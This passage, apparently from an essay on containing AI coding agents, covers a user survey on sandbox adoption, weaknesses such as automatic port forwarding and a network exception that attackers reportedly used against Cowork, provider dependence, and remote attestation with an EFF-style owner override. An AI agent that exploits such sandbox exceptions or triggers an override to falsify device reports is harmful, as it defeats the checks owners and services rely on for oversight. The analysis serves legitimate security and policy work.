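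Inconvenience matters because owners have to choose to use these designs. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents. Of these, 26 used a sandbox, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never tried one. The 33 who had used one complained most often about networking and having to set up their tools again (eight people each), followed by sharing files (seven). But of the 35 who had never tried one, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Better sandboxing tools might win over people who doubt a sandbox is worth the effort, but those who have never considered one would need it to be on by default.

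The survey was informal and covered Prasakis's contacts and fellow students, a third of whom worked in security, so it is weak evidence about users in general. Prasakis used the answers to build a more convenient virtual machine, and accepted some risks to do so. For example, the machine automatically makes any network port the agent opens available on the laptop. Its switch for blocking internet traffic has to leave Claude's service reachable, which is the kind of exception attackers used against Cowork.

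Most of these designs also depend on a few companies. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. After the government's approval on 26 June, a set of US organisations got Mythos 5 back, and Fable 5 returned for users generally on 1 July. Customers still had Anthropic's other models throughout. But an organisation that allowed only hosted agents and relied on one of these two would have had to change its work at once, whereas a downloaded model would have kept running.

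Local designs reduce this dependence but do not end it. Even when a company runs Claude Desktop with another provider and turns off everything optional, the app downloads its virtual machine and some of its software from Anthropic.

### Computers their owners can change

Attestation has a different kind of drawback, because it gives other people influence over what an owner runs. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, argued this for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, when computer makers first proposed putting the necessary hardware in ordinary PCs. Schoen accepted that the hardware could improve security, but objected that it also let third parties enforce policies on a computer against its owner's wishes. A software company could use that power to exclude competitors' programs. LWN quotes the EFF's complaint that attestation doesn't distinguish between software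 that protects a computer's owner and software that protects the computer against its owner.

A general-purpose computer is valuable partly because its owner can replace any of its software without asking permission. People use this freedom to keep old machines working, remove spyware, and study how products behave. It also lets them run an AI agent that no large company has approved. If essential services accept only a short list of systems, owners can still replace their software, but they lose access to those services if they switch to a system that isn't on the list.

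As a remedy, the EFF proposed an "owner override", which would let the owner make the machine send a false report. Bechtold explains in *Owner Override* (2003) that a remote service could then no longer decide whom to serve based on the customer's software. Schoen argued in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the hardware would keep its basic security benefits, because only the owner could use the override, and the owner could still find out whether someone else had altered the machine.

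A company that wants its laptops monitored has no reason to use the override to falsify their reports, and employees couldn't use it because they don't own the laptops. Attestation would therefore still work for willing owners, provided an agent that controls the screen couldn't trigger the override itself. It would stop working against an owner who rejects oversight, the only case where the laptop's own checks are already gone. The full override seems incompatible with letting the service exclude that owner.

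A reasonable reply is that only high-stakes services need to exclude anyone. A payments system or a laboratory's ordering service could require an approved device, while the owner could still run anything elsewhere. Android phones offer some evidence on whether such limits last. GrapheneOS, an independent, security-focused version of Android, can fail the Google Play Integrity check that many apps use to decide which phones to trust. In mcc's thread *it might actually be over*, the GrapheneOS project wrote that the vast majority of Android apps work on its system and that about 10% of banking apps block it.

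That estimate comes from a party to the dispute, but it suggests that most services haven't imposed the strictest check they could. Others see the checks spreading. PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) reports that some users of alternative systems have lost access to banking apps and even to X. X is a social network, which is hard to describe as a high-stakes resource. The article also describes GrapheneOS's objection to a proposed European replacement for Google's service, which would let phone companies manage the list of acceptable systems.

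Services can avoid some of this dependence. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* shows developers how to use Android's standard hardware attestation and accept the signing keys of other operating systems, without relying on Google's servers. A bank could then admit an operating system based on its security, regardless of who made it. Someone still has to decide which systems qualify, and a person who compiles their own version of Android may never get it approved.

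Airlock's guarantees don't depend on the host operating system, so a service could in principle narrow its request to proof about the supervisor and the agent's virtual machine, and let the owner change the rest of the computer. The owner would still need approved hardware and firmware, and the service would refuse access if the owner altered the supervisor.

A bank may be able to accept logins from unverified devices if it limits how much the customer can pay from each one in a day, or delays large payments until the customer confirms them on another device. The bank would be checking the payment itself, and wouldn't need to know which agent or operating system had requested it.
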